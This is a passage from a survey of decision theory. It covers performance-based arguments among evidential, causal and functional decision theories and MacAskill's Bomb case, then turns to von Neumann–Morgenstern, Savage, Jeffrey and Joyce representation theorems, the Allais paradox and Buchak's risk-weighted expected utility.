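- Light on, pay for the box: $3,000, since the box must hold the cheque
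- Light on, take it for free: 2/3 × $6,000 − 1/3 × $4,000 = $2,667
- Light off, pay for the box: 1/3 × $3,000 − 2/3 × $7,000 = −$3,667
- Light off, take it for free: −$4,000, since the box must hold the invoice

According to EDT, she should pay for the box whatever the light shows. But before she looks, she expects to lose $2,000 on average if she pays for it and to gain $1,000 if she takes it for free. So she pays the $2,000 fee to avoid looking, takes the box for free, and loses $1,000 a round on average. A causalist looks at the light, takes the box for free whatever she sees, and gains $1,000 a round on average. Taking it for free is $3,000 better whether the box holds the cheque or the invoice, so the causalist's preference does not change as it did in the baseball case. Wells shows that the result still holds if the predictor is only 99% reliable.

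An evidentialist would do as well as the causalist if she could commit herself at the start to looking and then taking the box for free. Wells replies that the causalist cannot commit herself either, yet still does better.

Ahmed (2020) defends EDT in *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere*. He argues that Wells's example could describe any of four decision problems, and that evidentialists do at least as well as causalists in each of them. He also gives a case in which causalists have the same opportunities to make money as evidentialists but end up worse off. Weatherson reports that part of Ahmed's objection to Wells's comparison is that the two agents have different evidence. At the first stage, the evidentialist knows that she will follow EDT later, and the causalist knows that she will follow CDT. Isaacs and Levinstein agree that the two do not face the same decision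 problem.

Weatherson answers that the same is true of Newcomb's problem, where the causalist expects an empty box and the evidentialist expects a full one. If such a difference makes a comparison unfair, the original argument fails too. This seems right for players who know which theory they follow. An evidentialist could restrict the original argument to players who have not yet worked out what they will do. Wells's case can't be restricted in this way, because the evidentialist pays the fee only if she foresees her later choice.

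Weatherson's own case avoids the complaint. A fair coin lands, and only the player sees it. She announces "Up" or "Down", and a predictor who has foreseen her plan for each result then guesses how the coin landed. If her plan is to announce the same thing either way, or if her announcement surprises him, he guesses at random. Her payoffs are:

| | Predictor guesses heads | Predictor guesses tails |
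|---|---|---|
| Heads, "Up" | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, "Down" | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, "Up" | 40 | 28 |
| Tails, "Down" | 0 | 44 |

After heads, everyone should announce "Up". After tails, a player who announces "Down", as predicted, reveals how the coin landed and gets 44. A player who announces "Up", as predicted, leaves the predictor unable to tell how it landed and gets 34 on average. According to EDT, a player should announce "Down" after tails.

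Causal theories disagree about this case, and Weatherson counts four different verdicts among them. He uses Gallow's theory, on which she should maximise the wealth her choice creates. After tails, saying "Up" adds 12 compared with an unexpected "Down", which would have earned her 22 on average. Saying "Down" adds only 4 compared with an unexpected "Up", which would have led the predictor to guess heads and earned her 40. A follower of Gallow therefore says "Up" after both heads and tails, so her announcement gives the predictor no information about the coin.

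- EDT: 40 after heads and 44 after tails, an average of 42
- Gallow's theory: 220 after heads and 34 after tails, an average of 127

Different beliefs at the time of choice don't explain the gap, since after tails both players know the same things. However, an evidentialist can point out that after tails she gets 44 and her rival gets 34, and that after heads they make the same announcement. She never picks an act with a worse average return, given what she knows. She is poorer because her plan for tails means that announcing "Up" after heads reveals how the coin landed. Weatherson's case therefore counts against EDT only if the argument compares people who follow different theories, rather than individual acts.

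The same split appears in a case from Isaacs and Levinstein. Captors toss a fair coin, and will free John if it lands heads and torture him if it lands tails. In each of two rounds he sees a light, which is 90% likely to be green after heads and 90% likely to be red after tails. If he sees red, he can pay $1 to make sure any later light is red too. The captors erase his memory between rounds, and he knows he would decide the same way each time.

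If John doesn't pay a dollar, a red light makes torture 90% likely. If he does pay, red lights become more common and therefore weaker evidence of torture, and in one version of the case the probability falls to about 87%. According to EDT he should pay, but payers are tortured exactly as often as non-payers, so it is hard to see what he gets for his dollar. Payers do better per red light seen, but per person they are worse off by what they paid. Isaacs and Levinstein restate Ahmed and Price's four steps with not paying as the better option, and consider this a stronger case against EDT than those of Arntzenius and Wells.

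### What counts as the same choice

All these comparisons assume that the people in them faced the same choice. Schwarz, in a blog post also called *Why ain'cha rich?*, imagines a dinner at which known causalists choose from a five-star menu and known evidentialists choose between rotten rat meat and stale bread. The causalists eat better, and this is no evidence for CDT. But philosophers on each side of Newcomb's problem have their own idea of what makes two choices the same:

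- Ahmed groups choices by the information the agent has when she chooses, and one-boxers come out ahead.
- Schwarz groups them by all the relevant facts outside the agent's control, including the contents of the opaque box, and two-boxers come out $1,000 ahead.
- Defenders of FDT treat even the game with two transparent boxes as one kind of situation, whatever the player sees in them. Players who would take one box there usually find a million in it, so FDT comes out ahead of both CDT and EDT.

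Schwarz admits that he cannot justify his grouping without begging the question, and he thinks nobody else can justify theirs either. The argument then cannot be settled this way, because each standard of comparison assumes the theory it is supposed to support. Causalists hold fixed whatever one's act cannot cause, while evidentialists let the contents of the box vary with the evidence the act provides.

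That diagnosis seems correct for comparisons between acts, and it explains why the bridge principle is harmless when a fair coin, rather than a prediction, determines whether the box is filled. All three groupings then give the same result. Where they differ, more data on winnings cannot help decide between them, since the parties already agree on how much everyone wins.

Comparing the followers of whole theories avoids the circularity, but the winner then depends on the problem. In *Success-First Decision Theories*, Greene (2018) denies that evidentialists' greater wealth in Newcomb problems vindicates EDT, because their success does not generalise. A fairer test might score each theory over many problems, but someone would have to choose the problems, and small details can reverse the result. If the payoff of 400 in Weatherson's game is changed to *x*, EDT still averages 42 and Gallow's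 theory averages (108 + *x*)/4, so EDT does better whenever *x* is below 60. Changing *x* does not affect what either theory recommends, as long as *x* is positive.

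## Measuring the performance of a whole theory

Before comparing the performance of decision theories, we must decide what to score and over which problems. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a case in which the theory that does better depends on these choices. A blackmailer has written a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, a letter goes out to the victim, and only a $1,000 payment from the victim can stop publication. The blackmailer therefore runs the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. She always recognises people who would pay, but she mistakes 0.09% of those who would refuse for payers.

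| | Average loss among people who get the letter | Average loss among everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Would pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Would refuse | $1,000,000 | $900 |

According to CDT and EDT, a victim who has received the letter should pay, but according to FDT she should refuse. Nobody disputes that payers do far better than refusers among people who get the letter, or that refusers do slightly better overall because they rarely get one.

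An argument from performance must assume that the right theory is the one that scores best on the chosen metric. The metric might score a single act, a lasting disposition or an algorithm that an engineer installs in a machine. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill (2019) objects that Yudkowsky and Soares switch between metrics, sometimes counting what followers of functional decision theory earn, sometimes the average result of facing one dilemma repeatedly, and sometimes utility in possible worlds other than the agent's own.

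### The right act and the right disposition

MacAskill distinguishes a criterion of rightness from a decision procedure. Checkmate is the criterion for winning at chess, but a player who thinks only about checkmate will probably lose to one who follows rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early. Similarly, a utilitarian may believe that the right act is whatever maximises total wellbeing, but that she will do more good by keeping her promises than by trying to calculate the total.

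Philosophers usually present CDT as a criterion for acts, and one act it can recommend is becoming a person who will violate it. Suppose a causal decision theorist learns on Monday that a 99% accurate predictor will study her on Tuesday and that she will face Newcomb's boxes on Wednesday. On Monday someone offers her a pill that would turn her into a one-boxer. Taking it would cause the predictor to expect one-boxing, so she can expect $990,000 if she takes it and $11,000 if she doesn't. CDT therefore recommends taking the pill. If the offer came on Wednesday morning, after the prediction, CDT would recommend turning it down, because the pill could only cost her $1,000.

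MacAskill suggests using causal expected utility to assess acts, characters and everything else. A two-boxer can therefore agree that parents should raise their children to be one-boxers, and still maintain that taking both boxes is the right act. Similarly, MacAskill thinks the right act in a prisoner's dilemma may be to defect even if it is better to be the sort of person who cooperates, for instance because other people can tell what sort of person one is. In his view, the disposition to cooperate is then rational but the act it leads to is not, so nothing is both rational and irrational.

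Yudkowsky and Soares find it strange that people could be worse off for adopting the correct decision theory. They ask readers to imagine hiding decision theory textbooks from their loved ones, in case their loved ones adopt the "correct" theory and suffer for it. This is strange but not contradictory, and many utilitarians are comfortable with the same implication of their own theory. It is an objection to CDT only if we add that an act is right only if the best disposition would produce it, which two-boxers deny.

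### What a policy-maker should teach

Sjölander thinks the debate has stalled partly because philosophers say one theory outperforms another without defining performance. He proposes a metric for a policy-maker who could impose a decision theory on a whole population, perhaps through education. The metric is E(*U*(*d*)), the average utility the population would have if an intervention set everyone's decision theory to *d*.

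He defines this with structural equation models, a standard tool in the statistics of cause and effect. Each variable has an equation that determines it from its causes and an "error term", which stands for every influence the model leaves out. For the smoking lesion problem, the equations are roughly:

- Lesion := *f*(error)
- Decision theory := *f*(error)
- Beliefs := *f*(decision theory, error)
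- Smoking := *f*(decision theory, beliefs, lesion, error)
- Cancer := *f*(lesion, smoking, error)
- Utility := *f*(smoking, cancer, error)

The functions can take any form. One complete set of error terms fixes everything about one agent, so a distribution over error terms describes a population. To work out what would have happened if an agent had smoked, one deletes the equation for smoking, replaces that variable with "smokes" in the other equations, and recalculates. Deleting the equation for decision theory and setting that variable to "CDT" for everyone gives E(*U*(CDT)).

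Sjölander then assumes that the beliefs each theory relies on are correct, and that a theory affects utility only through the act it leads to. The second assumption would fail if, say, following CDT made people introspective and miserable. Under these assumptions, he proves that CDT scores at least as well as any theory that prescribes the same act to everybody. This includes EDT, because agents with correct beliefs about the population averages will all reach the same answer.

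The proof is short. If a theory affects utility only through the act it prescribes, then imposing a theory that prescribes act *a* yields E(*U*(*a*)), the average utility if everyone were made to do *a*. CDT, by definition, picks the act with the highest such average.

The metric favours CDT here because it measures causal effects, which CDT maximises. An evidentialist might prefer to score each theory by the average utility of the people who actually follow it, and the theorem does not apply to that score. Sjölander's metric seems better for a policy-maker, who wants to know what her policy would bring about. An individual can accept this and still ask why the theory that is best to impose on everyone should be the right one for her.

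Sjölander also proposes a new theory, personal decision theory, on which agents maximise their own utility instead of the population's average. Suppose smoking suits 60% of people and abstaining suits the rest, and that utility is 1 for those who do what suits them and 0 for everyone else. If everyone follows CDT as he defines it, everyone smokes and average utility is 0.6, compared with 1 if everyone follows personal decision theory. He proves that under his assumptions no theory scores higher. However, "correct beliefs" now means that each person knows exactly how each act would turn out for her, so it is unsurprising that she does well. Sjölander suspects that some authors already understood CDT as concerning the agent's own utility.

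In Newcomb's problem the assumption that a theory matters only through the act can fail, because the predictor may detect the theory and respond to it. Let *x* be the small prize and *z* the large one. Let *q*<sub>C</sub> be the chance that the predictor forecasts two-boxing if everyone's theory is set to CDT, and *q*<sub>E</sub> the chance if it is set to EDT. If the predictor is accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, the average winnings are:

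- CDT: *x* + *z*(1 − *q*<sub>C</sub>)
- EDT: *z*(1 − *q*<sub>E</sub>)

In Newcomb's problem, CDT outperforms EDT if *q*<sub>C</sub> − *q*<sub>E</sub> < *x*/*z*, where *q*<sub>C</sub> and *q*<sub>E</sub> are the chances of a two-boxing forecast if the agent adopts CDT or EDT respectively, and *x* and *z* are the smaller and larger prizes. With prizes of $1,000 and $1,000,000, *x*/*z* is 0.001, so CDT does better only if adopting it instead of EDT raises the chance of a two-boxing forecast by less than 0.1 percentage points.

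| Two-boxing forecast under EDT | Two-boxing forecast under CDT | Average under EDT | Average under CDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | $990,000 | $11,000 |
| 50% | 50.05% | $500,000 | $500,500 |
| 50% | 50% | $500,000 | $501,000 |

The top row would fit a predictor who reads brain activity, and the bottom row would fit one who relies on age and sex. MacAskill gives an example like the bottom row, in which Scots tend to take one box, the English tend to take both, and the predictor looks only at nationality. The correlation between prediction and act might be strong enough for EDT to recommend one-boxing, but teaching EDT to the English would not put any more money in their boxes. Newcomb's problem is usually stated without specifying how the predictor works, so even fixing the metric does not determine which theory wins.

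A theory that prescribes randomising may outperform both. Suppose the predictor forecasts one-boxing for anyone who two-boxes no more than one time in ten. People who follow a theory that prescribes two-boxing exactly one time in ten then earn $100 more on average than people who always one-box.

### Experiments on acts and on theories

Greene compares decision theory to drug testing. A drug trial measures how one variable, such as recovery, depends on another, such as treatment. In his view, one-boxers and two-boxers disagree about which variable to manipulate. If an experimenter varies the act and holds fixed everything the act does not cause, two-boxing earns $1,000 more. If she varies the agent's decision theory before the prediction, theories that recommend one-boxing earn nearly $1 million more.

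Greene favours varying the theory, and calls decision theories designed to do well by this test "success-first". Clumsiness, false beliefs and bad luck can stop people from getting what they want, but he finds it odd to think that rationality could too. Once an experimenter has equalised goals, abilities, beliefs and luck, the people who do best should be the rational ones. The idea is attractive, but a two-boxer will say that the experimenter has not equalised luck in Newcomb's problem, because one-boxers are offered more money.

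The experiment starts when an agent could adopt a theory. If the predictor made the forecast before the agent was born, no theory she adopts can affect it. Greene says that an experiment on such a case would test whatever produced her rather than her theory. FDT has no such cut-off, because an accurate forecast matches the output of her decision procedure however long ago the predictor made it.

Greene examines several earlier success-first theories and finds none entirely satisfactory. David Gauthier proposed that an agent should carry out a plan if adopting it at some earlier time would have maximised expected utility. But he did not say how much earlier, and if that time is after the prediction, the best plan is to two-box. Edward McClennen's "resolute chooser" sticks to resolutions she has actually made, which doesn't help someone who first hears of the predictor when the boxes are already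 in front of her.

Christopher Meacham's "cohesive" theory avoids this problem by having the agent follow the strategy she would have chosen with her initial beliefs, before she had any evidence. If she reasons causally, that strategy depends on how likely she then thought it was that the prediction had not yet been made. With a near-perfect predictor, a probability below 0.1% favours two-boxing, because a plan to one-box can earn the million only if the predictor has yet to act. The threshold is again the ratio of the small prize to the large. It is hard to see what probability someone with no evidence should give to the time being earlier than a particular afternoon in July.

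MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, put the disagreement into a diagram. Each ordinary variable, such as the decision or the prediction, gets a partner that represents the mechanism behind it. The decision's partner is the agent's decision rule. In Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from the rule to the decision and, by way of the predictor's own mechanism, to the prediction. The theories then perform different operations on the same graph:

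- EDT conditions on the decision, which is evidence about the rule and so about the prediction.
- CDT intervenes on the decision, which cuts its link to the rule and leaves the prediction as it was.
- FDT intervenes on the rule, which changes the decision and the prediction together.

FDT also differs from CDT in two ways. It is "updateless", meaning that it evaluates a rule without considering what the agent has since observed. It also treats the rule as a logical object, so that changing the rule changes every copy of it. By varying these features separately, MacDermott and colleagues arrive at six theories. They compare the theories on Newcomb's problem, the twin prisoner's dilemma, and a version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes, in which the predictor supplies the million only if she expects the agent to take one box on seeing it.

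| | Newcomb | Transparent boxes | Twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | two boxes | two boxes | defect |
| FDT that updates | one box | two boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

Updateless CDT uses the ordinary physical notion of causation but still takes one box in both versions of Newcomb's problem, because it evaluates rules rather than acts. With transparent boxes and a 99% accurate predictor, its followers can expect $990,010, compared with $11,000 for followers of ordinary CDT or EDT. Updateless CDT differs from FDT only when playing against a twin, since changing one's own rule does not physically change the twin's.

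MacDermott and colleagues also describe how an agent could learn the probabilities each theory needs. For CDT, an experimenter would assign acts at random to similar agents, and for updateless CDT she would assign decision rules at random. These experiments are in effect Greene's two. Nobody can yet say, even in principle, what experiment to run for FDT, because there is no adequate theory of logical causation. The graphs show where the parties differ, but not which variable an agent ought to think of herself as setting.

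### The case for FDT from performance

Yudkowsky and Soares call performance their primary case for FDT. FDT's followers take one box in Newcomb's problem and smoke in the smoking lesion problem, which Yudkowsky and Soares regard as the profitable choices. In a passage that MacAskill quotes, they say that "utility has primacy". They accept that no theory can do best in every problem, since somebody could always punish its followers for following it. So they limit their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on her behaviour in the dilemma at hand. They know of no fair problem in which FDT systematically does worse than a rival.

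Yudkowsky and Soares have no precise definition of fairness, and they illustrate the difficulty with a game. Someone keeps a copy of an agent who follows FDT and punishes anyone who acts as the copy does. The punishment depends only on what people do, yet the original agent always loses, and followers of other theories may win. They think this game is unfair to her, and would compare her result with that of a follower of CDT who has to act differently from a copy of himself to avoid punishment. But they cannot say in general how to turn a problem that is unfair to one theory into an analogous problem that is unfair to another. They also concede that they do not know, on a formal level, "what optimality consists in".

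*On Functional Decision Theory* (Schwarz 2018) contains parts of Schwarz's referee report on their paper. He asks what it means for the outcome to "depend" on the agent's behaviour. If it means evidential dependence, EDT will often do better than FDT. If it means dependence on what would happen if she acted differently, causal decision theorists will say that Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the outcome also depends on the contents of a box she can't influence. Schwarz can vaguely see a reading on which FDT does better in many fair problems, but he considers that reading tailored to FDT.

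He also describes a problem in which FDT seems to do badly. A man is sure that having children would make him miserable. He has reason to believe that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, the man would probably not exist. He would rather exist in misery than not at all, so under FDT he should have children. Followers of CDT in his position don't have children, and they live much better lives.

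An engineer who wants a successful agent might not need FDT. Schwarz points out that a causal decision theorist with enough pride would rather be ruined than pay a blackmailer, and that prisoners who care about each other as much as about themselves will both stay silent. He would build an agent that follows CDT and cares about others. It would still take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks such situations practically never arise in a world like ours. If an engineer can raise an agent's score by changing what it wants, a high score is not by itself evidence that its decision theory is correct.

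MacAskill adds that the best theory for an agent to follow depends on the world she lives in. For example, if people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope his child followed something else. He suspects that the best procedure for anyone is a collection of rough heuristics unlike any of the standard theories.

Abram Demski, a defender of updateless theories, replied to MacAskill with a more definite metric. He scores a policy by its expected utility before the agent has observed anything, using the probabilities that define the problem. MacAskill objected that, by this metric, someone who used to think she preferred avocado sandwiches but has since discovered that she prefers hummus would have to choose avocado. Demski answered, correctly it seems, that the highest-scoring policy is to choose whichever she turns out to like.

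MacAskill's Bomb case is harder. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it, and Right is empty but costs $100 to take. A predictor, now long dead, put the bomb in Left only if she predicted that the agent would take Right, and her predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion cases. The predictor left a note saying that she predicted Right. On FDT, the agent should take Left. MacAskill thinks this violates one of the most basic constraints on any decision theory, that someone who knows exactly what each option will bring should take the best one.

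By Demski's metric, Left is the better policy. An agent disposed to take Right pays $100 every time, while one disposed to take Left pays nothing and burns to death once in 10<sup>24</sup> cases. Right would be the better policy only if burning to death were worse than losing $10<sup>26</sup>. MacAskill can accept this arithmetic and still deny that a woman who can see the bomb should be guided by how unlikely it once was. More facts about utility cannot resolve this disagreement, which is over whether to measure utility from before or after she sees the bomb.

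### Whether winning is enough

Clifton and DiGiovanni (2024), in *Winning isn't enough*, extend this kind of criticism from decision theories to norms of belief. They see a pervasive feeling in the AI safety community, where they work, that we should choose the norms of rationality that win. They argue that every way of making "winning" precise either allows a very wide range of beliefs and decisions or measures something that people don't ultimately care about.

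People with many different sets of beliefs can avoid guaranteed losses. Some methods are certain to approach the best possible results over enough trials, but this is little help with a decision that nobody gets to repeat. A good track record supports a method only if whatever made it work before is still operating. That assumption also needs a justification, and appealing to another track record raises the same problem again. Clifton and DiGiovanni conclude that people must also rely on "non-pragmatic" principles, which are accepted for reasons other than performance. Their examples include Occam's razor, which favours simpler hypotheses, and the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when there is no reason to distinguish between them.

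The blackmail case shows why even a definite metric needs this kind of help. If the blackmailer mistakes 0.09% of refusers for payers, refusing costs $900 on average and is the better policy. At 0.11%, refusing costs $1,100 and paying is better. Someone who has never met such a blackmailer must get a probability from some other source before she can score either policy.

Some readers replied that nobody believes avoiding guaranteed losses is a sufficient guide to action, and that "winning" is loose enough to cover fitting one's beliefs to the evidence. Clifton and DiGiovanni answered that this looseness was part of their complaint. Another reader thought talk of winning usefully draws attention to how a choice can determine whether a situation arises at all, as in the blackmail case. That is true of dispositions, and a causal decision theorist can accept it. But she will not accept that it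 should guide someone who already has the letter, and she does not have to, whatever the count of winnings.

Defenders of FDT sometimes say that they care about the utility people actually get, not about expected utility under any particular definition. Averaging actual utility avoids the choice of a prior, but the result depends on which problems people face. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that problems like Newcomb's are common because people constantly predict one another. Schwarz thinks a good causal decision theorist with suitable feelings would handle the ones that matter. Observation could at least help with that part of the dispute by showing how often people meet predictors who respond to their way of deciding, and how much they lose when they do.

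## Axioms and representation theorems

When a gamble is repeated many times, performance seems to support expected utility theory. By the law of large numbers, someone who maximises expected utility will almost certainly outperform a follower of any given rival rule over a long enough series of independent gambles. But many gambles come only once, and according to *Exceeding Expectations* (2018), the standard defence of the theory appeals instead to representation theorems. A representation theorem is a proof that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms chooses as if she were maximising some quantity, such as expected utility.

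### Utilities from preferences

John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their theorem, which concerns lotteries with known chances, in 1944. Let *L* ≽ *M* mean that an agent likes lottery *L* at least as much as lottery *M*, and *L* ~ *M* that she is indifferent between them. Let {*L*, *p*; *N*, 1 − *p*} be a lottery that leads to *L* with probability *p* and to *N* otherwise. The axioms, for all lotteries, are:

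- Completeness: *L* ≽ *M* or *M* ≽ *L*. She can compare any two lotteries.
- Transitivity: if *L* ≽ *M* and *M* ≽ *N*, then *L* ≽ *N*.
- Continuity: if *L* ≽ *M* and *M* ≽ *N*, then *M* ~ {*L*, *p*; *N*, 1 − *p*} for some *p*. Some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as the one in between.
- Independence: for any *p* above 0, *L* ≽ *M* if and only if {*L*, *p*; *N*, 1 − *p*} ≽ {*M*, *p*; *N*, 1 − *p*}. Mixing both lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, never changes her preference.

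Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent obeys all four axioms exactly when there is a utility function whose expected value ranks lotteries as she does.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* uses holidays to show how lotteries measure utility. Someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam. If she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, Bangkok lies three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff on her utility scale, which is 0.75 if Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. The choice of 0 and 1 is arbitrary.

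The theorem leaves open what these numbers measure. Buchak's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who both prefer one cup to a coin toss between none and two. One can't tolerate more than one cup, while the other enjoys each cup as much as the last but would risk a guaranteed cup only for a chance at something very valuable. If they maximise expected utility, the second cup must add less utility than the first for both of them, which seems to misdescribe the drinker who likes every cup equally. Some decision theorists avoid this problem by treating utility as just a convenient way to describe preferences, but then "maximise expected utility" means only "have preferences that obey the axioms".

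The theorem also does not show that the agent averages utilities. If each outcome has the value *v* = 2<sup>*u*</sup>, where *u* is its utility, ranking lotteries by the probability-weighted geometric mean of *v* gives the same preferences as ranking them by expected utility.

The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* explains how representation theorems are meant to justify expected utility theory. A theorist imposes axioms on preferences, argues for the bridge principle that these axioms are requirements of rationality, and proves that anyone who satisfies them chooses as if maximising expected utility.

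### Probabilities from preferences

Leonard Savage's 1954 theorem does not assume known chances. It concerns preferences between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Adding another egg to an omelette, for instance, yields a large omelette if the egg is fresh and a ruined one if it is rotten. As *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility* (2017) recounts, Savage proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy seven axioms behaves as if she followed expected utility theory.

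Her probabilities come from her preferences between bets. If she would rather bet on rain than on snow for the same prize, she evidently thinks rain more likely, assuming the prize is worth as much to her in either weather. If there are enough finely divided events to compare, such preferences determine exact probabilities. Savage's counterpart to Independence is the sure-thing principle: if two acts have the same outcomes whenever *E* is false, her preference between them should depend only on what happens if *E* is true.

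Richard Jeffrey's theory, which Ethan Bolker axiomatised in 1966, needs no separate categories of act, state and outcome. The agent ranks propositions by how much she would like them to be true. For incompatible propositions *X* and *Y*,

U(*X* or *Y*) = U(*X*) × P(*X* | *X* or *Y*) + U(*Y*) × P(*Y* | *X* or *Y*)

If an agent assigns *X* a utility of 1, *Y* a utility of 0 and "*X* or *Y*" a utility of 0.75, she must consider *X* three times as likely as *Y*. Unlike in Savage's theory, her preferences do not always determine a unique set of probabilities.

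The textbook chapter *Risk* uses this equation to argue for expected utility. If choosing an act amounts to making "*X* or *Y*" true, the act's utility must be the weighted average of the utilities of *X* and *Y*. But someone who thinks a gamble can be worth less than the weighted average of its outcomes has just as much reason to reject the equation.

### The Allais choices

Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to Independence in 1953. Someone will draw one of 100 tickets, and each row is a gamble:

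| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| B | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| C | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |
| D | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer A to B, since a 10% chance of $5 million seems better than an 11% chance of $1 million. Most also prefer D to C, since they would rather have a certain million than run a 1% risk of getting nothing. Let *u*<sub>0</sub>, *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>5</sub> be the utilities of $0, $1 million and $5 million. For an expected utility maximiser:

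- A over B requires 0.1*u*<sub>5</sub> + 0.9*u*<sub>0</sub> > 0.11*u*<sub>1</sub> + 0.89*u*<sub>0</sub>, so 0.1*u*<sub>5</sub> + 0.01*u*<sub>0</sub> > 0.11*u*<sub>1</sub>.
- D over C requires *u*<sub>1</sub> > 0.89*u*<sub>1</sub> + 0.1*u*<sub>5</sub> + 0.01*u*<sub>0</sub>, so 0.11*u*<sub>1</sub> > 0.1*u*<sub>5</sub> + 0.01*u*<sub>0</sub>.

These contradict each other, whatever the utilities.

The preferences break Independence. Let *R* be a lottery with a 10/11 chance of $5 million and a 1/11 chance of nothing. A gives an 11% chance of *R* and B gives an 11% chance of $1 million, with nothing otherwise. C and D are the same as A and B, respectively, except that they give $1 million instead of nothing in the other 89% of cases. Independence requires someone who prefers *R* to a sure $1 million to prefer A to B and C to D, and someone with the opposite preference to prefer B to A and D to C.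 The sure-thing principle has the same implication, because the gambles in each pair differ only on tickets 1 to 11.

Some defenders of expected utility reply that the table misdescribes the outcomes. They say that an agent who chooses C and draws ticket 1 gets no money and also regrets having passed up a certain million. Counting the regret removes the contradiction, but the regret may have to be severe. If *u*<sub>0</sub>, *u*<sub>1</sub> and *u*<sub>5</sub> are 0, 1 and 1.5, then without regret C has an expected utility of 1.04 and D has 1. For C to fall below D, the regret must lower the agent's utility by more than four times what the first million adds.

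The reply also risks implying that almost no pattern of choices violates the axioms, because any feature of a choice could count as part of its outcome. Since the axioms cover every lottery over outcomes, the agent would need preferences about impossible lotteries, such as one in which she regrets passing up a guaranteed million that nobody offered her.

### Risk-weighted expected utility

Buchak changes the averaging rule instead. Order a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>*n*</sub>, and let *p*<sub>*i*</sub> be the probability of getting *x*<sub>*i*</sub> or something later in the list. The gamble's risk-weighted expected utility is

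*u*(*x*<sub>1</sub>) + Σ *r*(*p*<sub>*i*</sub>) × [*u*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) − *u*(*x*<sub>*i*−1</sub>)]

where the sum runs from *i* = 2 to *n*. The risk function *r* never decreases, and it is 0 at 0 and 1 at 1. If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. With *r*(*p*) = *p*² and utilities of 0, 1 and 1.5:

- A: 0.1² × 1.5 = 0.015
- B: 0.11² × 1 = 0.0121
- C: 0.99² × 1 + 0.1² × 0.5 = 0.9851
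- D: 1

So the agent prefers A to B and D to C. With this risk function, she has these preferences whenever the utility of $5 million is between 1.21 and 2.99. Raising her chance of $1 million from 99% to 100% adds 0.0199 to a gamble's value, while raising it from 10% to 11% adds only 0.0021. Under expected utility theory, each change adds 0.01.

Buchak's theory also has a representation theorem, whose axioms replace the sure-thing principle with two weaker conditions. One is a separability condition that covers only gambles that rank the states in the same order. It does not apply to the Allais choices, because ticket 1 does better than ticket 50 in B and worse in C. Preferences that obey the axioms determine a unique probability function, a unique risk function, and utilities up to the choice of zero and unit. Both theories have a theorem, so having one gives expected utility theory no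 advantage. The remaining dispute is whether rationality requires the full sure-thing principle or only the weaker conditions.

Each side can point to drawbacks in the other's view. Richard Pettigrew and Rachael Briggs both argue that only expected utility maximisers are rational, and Briggs adds that agents who follow Buchak's theory lose a valuable tool for simplifying decisions. Buchak rejects their arguments but grants that they reveal some drawbacks of her theory.

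Expected utility theory has an awkward consequence, which the economist Matthew Rabin proved in 2000. If someone would reject an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 no matter how wealthy she was, she must also reject an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, however large. The theory can explain her caution about small bets only by supposing that extra money quickly loses its value to her, and this effect compounds over larger amounts.

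### Joyce's theorem and the causal dispute

Savage assumed that acts do not alter which state obtains, which suits CDT, while Jeffrey used probabilities conditional on the act, which makes his theory a version of EDT. It might therefore seem that choosing between their axioms would settle Newcomb's problem. Joyce's theorem of 1999 shows that a common set of axioms can serve both theories. It covers an agent's preferences and beliefs under suppositions, and yields a single formula for the value of an act:

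V(*A*) = Σ P(*S* ‖ *A*) × U(*S* and *A*)

Here P(*S* ‖ *A*) is the probability of state *S* on the supposition that she performs *A*, and the formula works with either theory's way of supposing an act. Evidentialists and causalists can both satisfy Joyce's axioms, so his theorem does not settle which theory is right. Joyce defends CDT on other grounds.

An agent's preferences can even reveal her beliefs about causes. In *Subjective Causality* (2024), the agent has preferences about interventions that set variables to particular values. If these preferences satisfy five axioms, she chooses as if maximising expected utility relative to some causal model, and strengthening one axiom makes the model unique in all circumstances she considers possible. But the theorem does not support CDT over EDT, because it starts from preferences about interventions.

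An axiom that mentions causation can distinguish between the two theories. *The Sure Thing Principle Leads to Instability* discusses a version of the sure-thing principle for an event *E* that does not causally depend on the choice. Under this principle, if two acts are equally rational supposing that *E* is false, then one is at least as rational as the other overall if and only if it is at least as rational supposing that *E* is true.

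Suppose that, in Newcomb's problem, the transparent box pays its $1,000 only if the opaque box is full. If the opaque box is empty, both choices bring nothing, and if it is full, taking both boxes brings $1,000 more. According to the principle, the agent should therefore take both. According to EDT, she should take only the opaque box, which has an expected value of $990,000, compared with $10,010 for taking both. CDT satisfies the principle, but a one-boxer has no more reason to accept the principle than to accept causal dominance. Even a causalist may hesitate, because the paper argues that the principle, with minimal further assumptions, leads to the kind of instability found in Death in Damascus, where an option looks worse once the agent expects to choose it.

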